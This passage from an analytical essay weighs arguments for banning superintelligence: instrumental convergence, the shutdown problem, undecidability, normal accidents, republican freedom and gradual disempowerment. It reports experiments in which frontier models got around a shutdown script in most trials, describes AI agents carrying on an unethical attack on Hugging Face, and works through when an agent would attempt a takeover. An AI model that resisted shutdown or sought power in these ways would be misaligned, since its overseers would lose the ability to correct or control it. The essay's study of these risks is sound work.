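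That claim is about methods, and it doesn't imply that every possible superintelligence would kill people. MIRI says it expects that "there are ways in principle" to build AI without these defects, though it regards them as a long-term hope that may take several generations of researchers. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% if governments don't intervene aggressively and soon, but someone could agree with that figure and still expect a safe superintelligence in the next century.

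The qualification is also vague. A new way of rewarding a neural network would presumably still be "remotely like" current techniques, whereas a system whose reasoning people could read and check line by line might not be. Many possible improvements fall between these two, and people who accept the thesis could disagree about whether a particular one was enough of a change. A law that ended a ban once methods had changed enough would lead to the same disagreement.

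### From useful power to a takeover

Several philosophers have accepted that power is useful for most goals and denied that much follows from it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often run together:

- Power would help agents with many different goals.
- Many agents would seek power.
- Many agents would seek so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

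Only the last claim leads to catastrophe, and the first is much weaker. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An agent with several goals may refuse to sacrifice most of them for one. It would take over only if it cared very little about what happens to people, or cared about something else enough to outweigh that concern.

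Thorstad also thinks that showing a system is misaligned is not enough to show that it is dangerous. A system that valued people's drinking green tea slightly too highly would be misaligned, but nobody would need to worry about it. Researchers have real examples of training gone wrong. One agent, which had learned to open chests with keys, collected keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. But that was a very simple system in a game, and Thorstad expects such mistakes to become rarer as systems learn from a wider range of situations, just as people make fewer of them with broader experience.

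Thorstad's direct evidence is weaker. Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence that gives everyone tumours to test cancer drugs quickly. Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would do this, and it refused for sensible reasons. But a system can give the right answer to a question about ethics and still act differently when it has a task to finish. Some of OpenAI's agents refused to join the attack on Hugging Face because it was unethical, and others carried on. The incident shows that developers can't infer how a system will act from its answers, but it doesn't establish Thorstad's third claim either, because none of the agents was trying to take over the world.

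Tarsney (2025) defends part of the argument mathematically in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He imagines an agent whose goals people know nothing about, so that it is as likely to favour one outcome as any other. The agent chooses the action with the highest *expected utility*, which is the sum of the values it gives the possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. It has more power when it has more options. Adding an option can't make the agent's best option worse, so the agent has no reason to prefer one position to another that offers all the same options and more.

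Often, though, two positions offer different sets of options, and neither set contains the other. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In another, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to a half, leaving each of the others at a sixth. The table gives the expected utility of each position, and of absolute power, for two agents. The easy-to-please agent values three outcomes at 1 and the last at 0. The hard-to-please agent values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0.

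| Position | Agent that is easy to please | Agent that is hard to please |
|---|---|---|
| Can rule out one outcome | 1 | 1/3 |
| Can make one outcome likelier | 5/6 | 1/2 |
| Can choose the outcome | 1 | 1 |

The easily pleased agent prefers to rule out the outcome it dislikes, while the other agent prefers to make the outcome it wants more likely. Ranking one of these positions as more powerful therefore wouldn't predict which one an unknown agent would choose. Tarsney proves more generally that no complete ranking of positions by power will predict the choices of agents with unknown goals.

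Absolute power is the exception, because an agent that can choose the outcome can get the best possible result for its goals, whatever they are. Tarsney shows that nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. The prediction that agents will seek power is therefore stronger for an agent with a good chance of taking over completely than for an ordinary agent in a crowded world. This makes the philosophical criticism less reassuring about superintelligence than about today's systems.

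Even then, an agent might not try to take control, because it could lose too much by failing. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent rates total control at 1 and a failed attempt at 0. If it rates its present situation at 0.9, it should try only if its chance of success is above 90%, but if it rates its present situation at 0.2, a chance above 20% is enough. Developers could make an attempt less likely by making takeovers harder, or by building systems that are content with what they can achieve under human control. But greater intelligence raises the chance of success, so precautions that deter a less intelligent system may not deter a more intelligent one.

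Tarsney doesn't claim that real AI systems will have random goals, and he is unsure how hard alignment will be. Other philosophers dispute details of the second premise. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* finds that rational agents with random desires tend to preserve those desires and to leave less to chance, but Tarsney reports that Gallow does not count power among the goals that agents tend to share. Southan, Ward and Semler's *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* denies that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. But a trained system could resist changes to its goals whether or not rationality requires it to.

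### Whether a superintelligence would let people switch it off

An obvious objection to the whole argument is that people could switch off a system that misbehaved. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) asks whether there is good reason to think they couldn't. He concentrates on the most important case, where a system is about to cause a catastrophe and people ask it to stop.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent will try to prevent its shutdown whenever it prefers what would happen if it stayed on. One assumption is that the agent cares only about results and not about whether it has tampered with the off switch. Thorstad thinks that a request to shut down changes the situation. When his dog picks up something disgusting on a walk, the dog would rather eat it, but drops it when told to. An AI system could likewise shut down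 when asked, either because it cares about respecting people's wishes or because it treats the request as evidence that carrying on would be disastrous.

Both reasons assume that the system already cares about people to some extent. An indifferent system could learn from the request that people expect a catastrophe, and carry on. Thorstad accepts this, but replies that anyone who predicts such indifference needs to defend the prediction, because a system can be imperfectly aligned without being totally indifferent. He gives the example of his dog, which doesn't always do what he wants but won't eat him.

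Experiments on current models give some support to both sides. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of math problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut them down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got around the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When a prompt told the models to comply, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the prompt said that shutdown took priority over everything else. Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated the resistance in three leading models by also explaining how to comply.

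Thorstad concludes that people should hesitate to treat such results as strong evidence that models resist shutdown when both the request and the reasons for it are clear. That seems right for these models, and the results favour the precautions view, since clearer instructions are an easy precaution to take. But nothing important depended on these tests, and researchers could repeat them after each failure. The argument's fourth premise is that people couldn't try again after a failure with a superintelligence.

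Some precautions against resistance reduce performance more. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents to have no preference between a longer and a shorter life, so that they would have no reason to avoid a shutdown. The agents collected coins on a small grid, and pressing a button gave them extra time. A conventional agent presses the button whenever extra time means more coins, while the neutral agent presses it only some of the time and so collects fewer. Thorstad calls this loss of performance a *safety tax* and doubts that it is worth accepting when the danger is unproven, though someone who expects a catastrophe would gladly accept it. If the method worked on a superintelligence with a loss of performance that society could accept, the risk would lie in the failure to use it.

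### One chance to get it right

On the argument's fourth premise, Yudkowsky and Soares compare a superintelligence to a space probe, whose defects often appear only after launch, when nobody can reach it. They think methods developed on weak systems will fail on the first system able to kill everyone, because it will operate under different conditions. Kraus asks why the weak systems and the dangerous one should differ so sharply. If AI systems improve in small steps, developers might learn enough at each step to make the next one safe.

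*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* develops this idea by arguing that people would need to align only a system slightly more capable than themselves. That system could help build a slightly more capable successor that people could still trust, and so on. It might even do this better than people, since one AI system may be able to interpret another more easily than people can.

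MIRI thinks it unsound to use AI systems that are not themselves aligned to solve alignment, and Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people could tell a correct solution from a wrong one. Small steps also don't guarantee a small total error. Suppose that each handover from one system to the next preserves the right goals with a probability of 98%, and that nobody ever repairs a mistake. After 20 handovers the chance that the goals are still right is

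0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67,

or about two in three. The figures are invented, and people might well catch some mistakes along the way. But a process of small steps is only as good as its checks, and the AI Security Institute has found that models are becoming harder to monitor as they improve.

Kraus also doubts that a hostile superintelligence would necessarily win. MIRI imagines a nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times faster than people, doing about 200 years of thinking each week. MIRI concedes that physical experiments would slow them down, and Kraus thinks the delay might be large. Better security at AI companies and biological laboratories would add obstacles, and other AI systems might side with humanity. Kraus finds Yudkowsky and Soares's takeover story implausible because its developers do no real safety testing and nobody suspects an AI system of starting a plague. The events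 of 2026 suggest that the real world is more watchful than the one in the story, though OpenAI's staff received a security alert about their agents and let the test continue.

Thorstad and Kraus have shown that nobody has proved the argument's conclusion, and MIRI's figure of 90% needs much more support than it has. But neither Thorstad nor Kraus has shown that present methods could keep a superintelligence under control. It is therefore unknown how far precautions could reduce the risk, and that uncertainty may still be a reason for a ban. Bengio thinks it is, because when a mistake could kill everyone, the people who want to go ahead should have to provide the evidence. Thorstad would put more of the burden of proof on those who predict the catastrophe.

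### What no program can decide

Some opponents of superintelligence claim to have a proof that it cannot be controlled. The computer scientist Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues published the best-known version in 2021 as *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. It can be put in three premises:

1. To guarantee that an AI system will be harmless whatever program it runs, people need a procedure that can tell, for every program, whether running it would cause harm.
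2. No such procedure can exist.
3. A superintelligence could run any program that a computer can run.

The second premise follows from a result Alan Turing proved in 1936. Some programs eventually stop, while others run forever. Turing showed that no program can always determine which will happen. Suppose a program called *Halts* could. A programmer could then use it to write another program, *Contrary*, which reads the text of any program and runs *Halts* to determine whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. *Contrary* runs forever if the result is "stops", and stops if the result is "runs forever".

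When *Contrary* is given its own text, it runs forever if *Halts* predicts that it will stop, and stops if *Halts* predicts that it will run forever. *Halts* is wrong either way, so no program can do what *Halts* was supposed to do.

Alfonseca and colleagues extend this to harm. Suppose a program, *Checker*, could always determine whether another program would hurt people. For any program, we could write a new one that runs the original in a harmless simulation and hurts somebody if the original stops. The new program does harm only if the original stops, so we could use *Checker* to determine whether any given program stops. Turing proved this impossible, so *Checker* cannot exist.

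The proof is correct, but it shows only that no single method can check the safety of every program. It doesn't show that any particular program is dangerous, or even that its safety is hard to check. A program that adds two and two and then stops is plainly harmless. Programmers have likewise proved that many useful programs stop, despite Turing's result. Engineers have gone further and proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. They designed it to be verifiable, so they didn't need a method that works on all software.

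The theorem also allows for a cautious checker, a program that approves a system only when it can prove the system safe and rejects everything else, including some harmless systems. No mathematical result rules out such a checker. It would never approve a dangerous system, but it might never approve a useful one. Drug regulators similarly keep a drug off the market when the evidence is inadequate, even though the drug may be safe.

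Another problem is that the same argument would show that laptops are too dangerous to make, since no general procedure can decide, for every program a laptop could run, whether it would do harm. People accept some risk from laptops. The precautions view likewise requires only that the risk be acceptable, so a proof that certainty is impossible doesn't refute it.

Roman Yampolskiy makes wider claims, not all of which depend on the theorem. He has argued in a series of works that people cannot fully explain, predict or verify the behaviour of a system much more intelligent than they are, and so cannot control it. He also argues that a proof of safety is only as reliable as the software that checks it, which itself needs checking, and that a superintelligence that could learn and rewrite itself would not stay within the class of programs that people know how to verify.

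Today's neural networks are nothing like seL4, and nobody could write the specification for a safety proof, because nobody has a complete formal definition of harm. Bengio traces the loophole problem to the same gap. These are better reasons for worry than the undecidability theorem, but they are facts about present knowledge. To show that no verifiable superintelligence is possible, Yampolskiy would need to prove that every useful design falls outside the verifiable class, and the theorem doesn't do that.

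The claim about prediction is also weaker than it appears. A spectator who can't predict Stockfish's moves can still predict that it will beat an amateur. Bostrom observes that if designers gave a superintelligence a stable goal, people could predict that it would pursue that goal, however clever its methods were. They would still need to know that the goal was right and that the system would pursue it acceptably, but this is the alignment problem, and undecidability adds little to it.

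### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave a different reason for thinking that some machines will always be dangerous. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, he argued that certain systems are bound to have serious accidents because of how their parts fit together. Applied to AI, the argument runs:

1. If a system has complex interactions and tight coupling, small failures will sooner or later combine into an accident that its operators cannot stop.
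2. Advanced AI systems have both properties.
3. Some of the resulting accidents would be catastrophic.

*Complex interactions* are ones that designers didn't plan and operators can't easily see. Interactions on an assembly line are simpler, because everyone can follow how a breakdown at one station affects the next. *Tight coupling* means that one event quickly leads to another, with little slack and no time to pause or try something else. Perrow placed industries on both scales. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so its staff usually have time to sort out a problem. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear power plant is complex and tightly coupled, so its operators may not understand what is going wrong and have no time to find out.

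Williams and Yampolskiy give the example of computer controllers, adopted by industry in the 1970s and 1980s, that adjusted themselves to the machinery they controlled. Some worked smoothly for a long time, suddenly swung back and forth violently, and then settled down again. The smooth running caused the failure because, while little was changing, the controller received too little information to keep its model of the machinery accurate. The model drifted until control failed, and the violent swings then supplied the missing information. An operator who didn't know this would have been baffled, and a long period of good performance gave no assurance that the controller would keep working.

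Perrow thought no form of management could fully solve the problem, because a plant that is both complex and tightly coupled needs opposite kinds of organisation at once. Its complexity calls for operators who can use their own judgment, since nobody at headquarters can foresee every combination of failures, but its tight coupling calls for strict central control, since there is no time for discussion.

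Perrow thought people should give up only some systems of this kind. He sorted technologies by how much harm their accidents could do and how expensive it would be to manage without them. He wanted people to abandon nuclear weapons and nuclear power. He would have restricted genetic engineering and shipping, which he thought too valuable to give up but too dangerous to leave unchanged. He would have tolerated and improved chemical plants and air travel, although he considered both complex and tightly coupled. So even if AI is also complex and tightly coupled, Perrow's theory doesn't imply that people should abandon it. That would also depend on how bad its worst accidents would be and how well people could do without it.

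Perrow later denied that Bhopal, Chernobyl and the loss of *Challenger* were normal accidents in his sense. He blamed the people in charge rather than the system, saying they had not tried hard enough to prevent these disasters. His theory covers only accidents that would still happen if everyone tried hard, and those may be a small share of the total.

### Organisations that rarely fail

High-reliability organisations, such as those that run aircraft carriers, have very few serious accidents, even though they operate the kinds of system that worried Perrow. According to Williams and Yampolskiy, they escape his dilemma by centralising their values and decentralising their decisions. Everyone has the same training and priorities, so managers can trust people on the spot to act without orders. Dietterich adds that a small group watches the whole operation for anything that known causes don't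 explain, and that teams practise improvising together to cope with surprises. The US Navy adopted such methods on its Aegis cruisers after one of them, the *Vincennes*, shot down an Iranian airliner by mistake in 1988.

However, a good record may owe something to luck. The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) using the history of American nuclear weapons, which had involved no accidental detonation or war. He found many more close calls than the record suggested, and safety measures had caused some of them. In the 1960s the US Air Force kept a bomber near its early-warning base at Thule in Greenland so that, if it lost contact with the base, the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed it. In January 1968 one of these bombers caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. None produced a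 nuclear explosion. If one had, it could have destroyed both the base and the bomber, making the accident look like a Soviet attack.

Williams and Yampolskiy describe an attempt by Shrivastava and colleagues to reconcile the theories by arguing that they apply at different times. On this account, the high-reliability researchers describe how a careful organisation can keep a dangerous system safe for years, and Perrow describes how that period ends. A good safety record makes people complacent, and they gradually depart from written procedures to save effort. The system then has little protection when an emergency suddenly requires everyone to work closely together.

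Shrivastava and colleagues also say that inevitability is "immaterial for practical purposes" if the accident is unlikely to happen while the system is in use. A plant that averages one normal accident every 10,000 years and runs for 50 years has only about a 0.5% chance of having one. That risk may be acceptable for a chemical plant but would be much too high for a system that could kill everyone, so the argument depends heavily on its third premise, about catastrophe.

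### Where AI falls on Perrow's scales

Advanced AI is complex in Perrow's sense. Developers can't follow the interactions inside a neural network, let alone those among thousands of agents that exchange messages and use one another's work. Williams and Yampolskiy expect normal accidents to increase as AI takes on larger roles, because people will understand less of the systems around it. Adding an AI monitor may help, but it also adds interactions.

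Coupling varies much more. An AI system that drafts letters for a person to read tomorrow is loosely coupled, even if its workings are poorly understood. An agent that can move money, change code and give orders to other agents within seconds is tightly coupled. Developers can loosen the coupling by adding delays, making actions reversible or using the circuit breakers that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. All of these slow the system down, so competing developers will tend to remove them. Still, coupling depends largely on how people choose to use AI, so this argument supports restricting certain uses more strongly than prohibiting a kind of system.

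The accidents of 2026 don't fit Perrow's theory very well. OpenAI's agents were complex, and they interacted in ways that nobody had planned. But staff had weeks of warnings, so they had time to stop the test, and they chose to carry on. Perrow would probably have classed the Hugging Face incident with Bhopal, as a failure by people in charge who could have done better.

High-reliability methods may not carry over to the most capable AI systems. They depend on operators who understand the system well and on small failures that people can study. If a superintelligence looked for ways around its operators, which a nuclear reactor does not do, the danger would come from its goals, and Perrow's theory would no longer be the right one.

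### Permanent or until methods improve

If the argument from goals and power is sound, it supports a ban until methods improve. Its first premise allows for a superintelligence with good goals, and its third is about training, which researchers may learn to do better. MIRI likewise wants a halt until people can align a superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, sets out a treaty that would last until development could proceed safely. They think this might take decades.

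Undecidability is the only one of the three arguments that could support a permanent ban on superintelligence itself, because no discovery will overturn Turing's proof. But it also has to assume that no useful superintelligence could belong to a verifiable class and that only a guarantee of safety is acceptable. The first assumption is unproven, and people reject the second for almost every other technology.

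Perrow's argument would justify abandoning a particular system only while it remained complex, tightly coupled and capable of catastrophe. If engineers found a simpler or more loosely coupled design, the reason for the ban would disappear. Someone who wants superintelligence banned forever, even if researchers solve alignment, therefore needs an argument that doesn't depend on accidents or loss of control, such as one about what safe AI would do to people's standing in the world.

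## Objections to AI that works as intended

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that a superintelligence would take away people's freedom even if it never malfunctioned and always meant well. His *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023) begins with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's 1970 remark that computers in control might, "if we're lucky", decide to keep people as pets. Most researchers who take this prospect seriously ask how to make the AI treat people kindly, but Sparrow objects to people being its pets at all.

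### Freedom under a kind master

Sparrow's idea of freedom comes from Philip Pettit, the leading modern philosopher of *republicanism*, a tradition that goes back to ancient Rome. Republicans reject the more familiar view that people are free if nobody stops them from doing what they want, because it would count a slave with an easygoing master as free. In *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit, 2026), the slave is still the clearest case of unfreedom, however much latitude the master allows, because the master could withdraw it at any time. Pettit calls this condition *domination*. One party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, which roughly means that the people affected have no control over the interference.

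Even a kind superintelligence would be able to interfere in this way with everyone, just as a benevolent dictator still has a dictator's power. Sparrow therefore expects people to try to please the system, as dogs and cats try to please their owners, and to struggle to make plans while worrying about how it will react.

Sparrow considers two ways a superintelligence might leave people free. The system might ask people what they want and then do it. Sparrow replies that citizens whose government consults them are free only because they can overthrow it if it stops listening. Engineers might instead design a system that could never want to act against people's interests. Sparrow accepts that freedom would require something like this, but he doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence. Fixing the system's motives permanently would also be dangerous, because its idea of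 people's interests might not match their own. He concludes that concern for freedom is a strong reason to halt research that might lead to superintelligence, though he allows that people might have reason to trade freedom for its benefits in some circumstances.

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, thinks this argument proves too much. If God exists, he could also interfere in people's lives whenever he chose, and nobody could remove him from power. Anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should therefore hope that God doesn't exist, a conclusion that many believers in republican freedom would not expect.

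Luck's solution is that people shouldn't want complete freedom. He imagines a decadent and fearful future humanity that decides to attack any alien civilisation that has or nearly has its own superintelligence. A friendly superintelligence that can overrule people would prevent these attacks, but one that can never act against people's interests would not. The one that can overrule people is plainly better, although it dominates them. Luck also cites Anca Gheaus's argument that parents should keep some uncontrolled power over their children, because without it the children would lose more than they gained in freedom.

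These examples show that other things can outweigh freedom, but not that domination is harmless. Luck's further example, of stopping terrorists by force, doesn't show even that much, because the police who stop terrorists answer to courts and voters, while the superintelligence Sparrow has in mind would answer to nobody. Luck isn't confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right sort of master. Pettit treats domination as a matter of degree, so the two sides disagree about how much freedom to give up and what to get for it. Someone with a disease that only a superintelligence could cure might think the trade fair.

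### A master that people can dismiss

Republicans think citizens can be free under laws that interfere with everyone, as long as they control the state that makes those laws. In *Preserving Republican Freedom*, Lovett and Pettit defend this position against Thomas Simpson, who argued that a people able to control its state could also dominate each of its members. If Simpson is right, nobody has ever been free in the republican sense, so a superintelligence couldn't take that freedom away. If Lovett and Pettit are right, an AI system could hold office without dominating anyone. For example, it might run a tax authority under published rules, with judges who could overturn its decisions and a parliament that could replace it.

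Sparrow assumes, following Bostrom and Yudkowsky, that a superintelligence could defeat any human attempt to limit its power. His argument therefore doesn't apply to a system that people can reliably dismiss. Whether anyone could build a superintelligence that people can dismiss is an engineering question, so his objection depends more on technical safety than it first appears to.

The hardest case is a superintelligence that could resist a shutdown but would never want to. Many alignment researchers would be delighted with it, but by Sparrow's standard it would still dominate people, because it could do as it liked if its wishes changed. He admits that guaranteeing it would never want to resist pushes republican intuitions to their limits. His standard may also be too strict, because most armies could overthrow their governments, yet citizens of stable democracies seem free. One difference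 is that a coup needs the cooperation of thousands of soldiers, any of whom can refuse, while a single superintelligence could act alone.

A legal right to dismiss the system would not be enough. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, points out that legislatures can safely delegate power to central banks because they can follow what the banks do and take the power back. A superintelligence would understand its supervisors far better than they understood it. Rost therefore wants people to have an override that works technically as well as legally and doesn't require abilities they lack.

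Rost tests a hypothetical governing superintelligence against six requirements and finds it fails four. Better institutions could probably fix two of the failures, by limiting the system's scope and making the surrounding arrangements more resilient. The other two are that citizens couldn't understand the reasons for its decisions and that it would dominate them. Rost thinks these need new political theory. The usual checks on power would also tend to fail together, because they all rely on people's ability to oversee the system. A monitor and a human reviewer fail together in the same way when they share a blind spot.

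It also matters who can shut down the system. If only one company or one president can, they can use it to dominate everyone else. Even a parliament that can shut it down may not dare to once hospitals, banks and power grids can't run without it.

### How people could become unnecessary

People could lose control of their societies without any superintelligence taking over. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that ordinary improvements in AI could cause this, even if every system met its specification.

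These objections start from why economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do. People steer these institutions deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. But the institutions also depend on people's work and thought, which gives them a reason to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative. The importance of this dependence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

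If AI became cheaper and better than people at most jobs, companies that kept their staff would lose business to those that replaced them, so managers would automate even if they would rather not. Wages would fall, people would have less to spend, and companies would have less reason to make what people want. A government that got its revenue from automated companies could neglect its workforce and would have little to fear from a general strike. If machines did the work of police and soldiers, the government wouldn't have to worry that they would refuse to fire on a crowd.

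Culture also changes as AI systems produce more of what people read and watch, and provide more of their companionship. In the past, beliefs that left people unable to work or feed themselves tended to die out with the people who held them. Once the economy runs without human labour, groups with such beliefs no longer fall behind.

These changes reinforce one another. Companies that grow rich from automation can buy political influence and use it to obtain laws that favour more automation. People might still have elections and property deeds but eventually be unable to use them to change anything important. At the extreme, they might be unable to get food.

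Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, describe a future in which most people starve although nobody set out to kill them. Robots gain legal rights and become the main earners, customers and voters. Landowners cover fields with solar panels because machines can pay more than hungry people can. The story shows how such a disaster could happen, but not that it is likely. It also depends on governments letting machines own property and vote, which they could refuse to do.

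The nearest real parallel is the *rentier state*, which gets its revenue from oil or other natural wealth instead of its citizens' work. *Position* (2026), which proposes a "token tax" on AI, names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples and says most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is badly wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which spend heavily on their citizens. But they give them little political power, which is more relevant here. Norway also has great oil wealth, but it was a democracy before it found the oil and remains one. So an independent source of revenue doesn't inevitably free a government from its people, but having strong institutions first may be important.

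### Everyone, or almost everyone

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes and the most detailed reply, accepts much of this story but denies that it ends with all of humanity losing power. It points out that when wages disappear, the income goes to the owners of the machines, who are people and would still decide what culture to pay for. Presidents and chief executives could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, and are few enough to coordinate. On this view, a small group of people would probably end up with nearly all the power, and only misaligned AI would disempower that group as well. The notes' guess is that if alignment were solved, everyone losing power would be about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

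This is a good reply for humanity as a whole, but it offers little comfort to most people. In a hypothetical economy that produces 100 units of income, 60 come from wages and 40 from capital. The poorer half of the population earns 20 of the wages and owns 2.5% of the capital, which yields 1, for a total of 21. Automation then triples output to 300, all of it from capital. The poorer half now receives 2.5% of 300, or 7.5, which is about 64% less than before.

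A transfer of 13.5 units, or 4.5% of output, would restore what they had lost. The money is easy to find, but the people who would have to approve the transfer no longer need anything from the people who would receive it. A token tax has the same weakness, since a government funded by it depends on AI companies for its revenue. *Position* urges governments to pass the tax before they lose the incentive to do so, but a later government could repeal it.

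Part of the disagreement is about what "aligned" means. If an aligned system does what its owner wants, a company's perfectly aligned system will help the company replace its workers and lobby against the tax. The process that Kulveit and colleagues describe could then advance far without any technical failure. If "aligned" means serving humanity's considered interests, gradual disempowerment would be a failure of alignment by definition. Developers can more easily test for alignment with an owner's wishes, and customers are more likely to pay for it.

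In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios leave out politics. The scenarios include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that holds it back, so society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. In real societies, people notice what is happening and form movements and counter-movements, and the expectation of powerful AI may cause serious conflict before the technology arrives. Jedlička is surely right that history rarely follows a smooth curve. But strikes and boycotts work because somebody needs the strikers' labour or the boycotters' money. Opposition would have to succeed while people still had that leverage, and they could be tempted to wait because the change is slow.

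Researchers have tested only small parts of the argument. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that people were giving up their own judgment. In some, users seemed to send personal messages exactly as Claude had written them. Severe potential for disempowerment appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000, although the rate was higher on subjects such as relationships, and the problem became more common over time. Users also gave higher ratings to conversations with greater potential for disempowerment. That finding supports one step in the argument, because a company that competes for approval has a reason to provide more conversations of this kind. It is not evidence about whether governments will stop listening to citizens.

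*AI Behavioral Science* (2025) summarises a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu and colleagues in which a government can redistribute income, regulate automation or repress its people. In the model, automation and repression are complements, so more of one makes the other more attractive. This result fits the rentier comparison, but it comes from a model rather than from observing any country.

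### A law against AI that works

The European Union already forbids some uses of AI even if the system works perfectly. Article 5 of its AI Act, as adopted in 2024, prohibits several practices, including *social scoring*, which means rating people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics. The ban applies if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated context, or to treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to what the person did. A council that used residents' quarrels with their neighbours to decide whose children got a school place would probably break this rule, even if it had recorded every quarrel correctly. According to the Act's preamble, the prohibited practices contradict the EU's values, including human dignity, equality and democracy.

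The same law allows AI for other uses, such as sorting job applications, but requires precautions. It therefore regulates AI that might go wrong and prohibits practices that are wrong even when the AI works as intended.

Some of the prohibitions were adopted for more than one reason. Article 5 bans most systems that infer people's emotions at work or school, partly because lawmakers doubted that the systems work and partly because employers and schools have so much power over the people they would watch. Better technology would address only the first concern. Police may use live facial recognition in public places for a few purposes, such as finding a kidnapped person, normally with prior approval from a court or an independent authority. Requiring approval is a republican sort of remedy because it puts the police's use of the technology under someone else's control.

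Article 5 of the EU AI Act is a precedent for prohibiting AI on moral grounds, but a limited one for prohibiting superintelligence. It mostly forbids particular uses of AI, much as Andrew Ng recommends, and allows people to build equally capable systems for other purposes, whereas a ban on superintelligence would apply to the capability itself.

### Whether these are claims about risk

Social scoring and domination are hard to describe as risks, because the wrong is part of the practice, not an accident that may follow from it. If Sparrow is right, people would be unfree from the day a superintelligence they could not remove existed. A thousand years without an accident would not reduce that harm, though someone could still call it a harm with a probability of 100% and argue about its severity.

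Gradual disempowerment is a risk, because it may or may not happen. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes it as a chain in which capable AI comes into wide use, displaces workers and leaves people unable to afford what they need to survive. Preventing this would largely mean managing how society adopts AI and meeting people's needs, which developers can't do by improving a model. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost both meaningful influence and every realistic means of getting it back. Dependence alone isn't enough, since people depend on electricity and still decide who runs the grid.

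Taxes, ownership rules and voting rights are precautions too, because they change the surroundings in which AI operates. If they could keep people in charge, the danger of gradual disempowerment would lie in missing precautions, which legislators would have to supply. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal analysis of AI agents, takes roughly this position. It suggests redistribution for people who lose their jobs and political remedies for other disempowerment, since people keep their votes and their power to regulate AI. This is reasonable as long as votes still decide what governments do, but Kulveit and colleagues fear that this will change. A ban on superintelligence alone would not remove their worry, because much less capable systems could replace most workers.

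Sparrow's argument, by contrast, supports a permanent ban on any superintelligence that people could not remove, even one that scientists had proved friendly. Institutions could help only by keeping the system removable. The "strong public buy-in" that the Statement on Superintelligence demands would not meet his objection, because a majority that voted for a kind master would also choose one for the minority and for later generations, and none of them could reverse the vote.

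## Which kinds of AI carry the risk

Few people who want to prohibit AI want to prohibit all of it. Johnnie Moore wants AI tools that cure disease, and Robert Sparrow's argument applies only to a superintelligence that people could not remove. Anyone who thinks the risk lies in one kind of AI itself, rather than in missing precautions, has to say how lawmakers could tell that kind from the rest. If lawmakers define it wrongly, a ban could outlaw useful systems and leave the dangerous ones legal.

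### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, thinks the worst danger comes from AI that combines *autonomy* (independence of action), *generality* (breadth of scope and adaptability) and *intelligence* (competence at cognitive tasks) (*Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre, 2025). A self-driving car has autonomy but can only drive. AlphaFold is better than people at one task, predicting the shapes of proteins. GPT-4 could attempt almost any written task, but it did few of them as well as an expert and took little action without a user. Aguirre thinks people can manage systems like these, though some need a lot of care. He compares a tool to a chainsaw and a system with all three properties to a pet tiger.

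A system that took control from people would need all three, because it would have to act without permission, cope with many kinds of obstacle and outdo the people trying to stop it. However capable they are, a system that only answers questions can't carry out a plan, and a chess program can't prevent people from switching it off.

This reasoning is much weaker for misuse, because a criminal can supply whatever the system lacks. A narrow program that could explain how to make viruses deadlier would be dangerous if a terrorist followed its instructions. Aguirre accepts this in a footnote, saying that an expert virology system should probably face stricter rules even if it is narrow and passive. So the combination identifies the systems that might escape human control, but not every system that could help cause a catastrophe.

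Aguirre uses the three properties to define five risk tiers, each with its own requirements. The highest tier also depends on the amount of computation, which he measures in floating-point operations (FLOP), meaning single additions or multiplications.

| Tier | Trigger | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on risk and use; possibly an approved safety case |
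| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Guaranteed limit on the risk of major harm, with a shutdown switch that nobody can remove |
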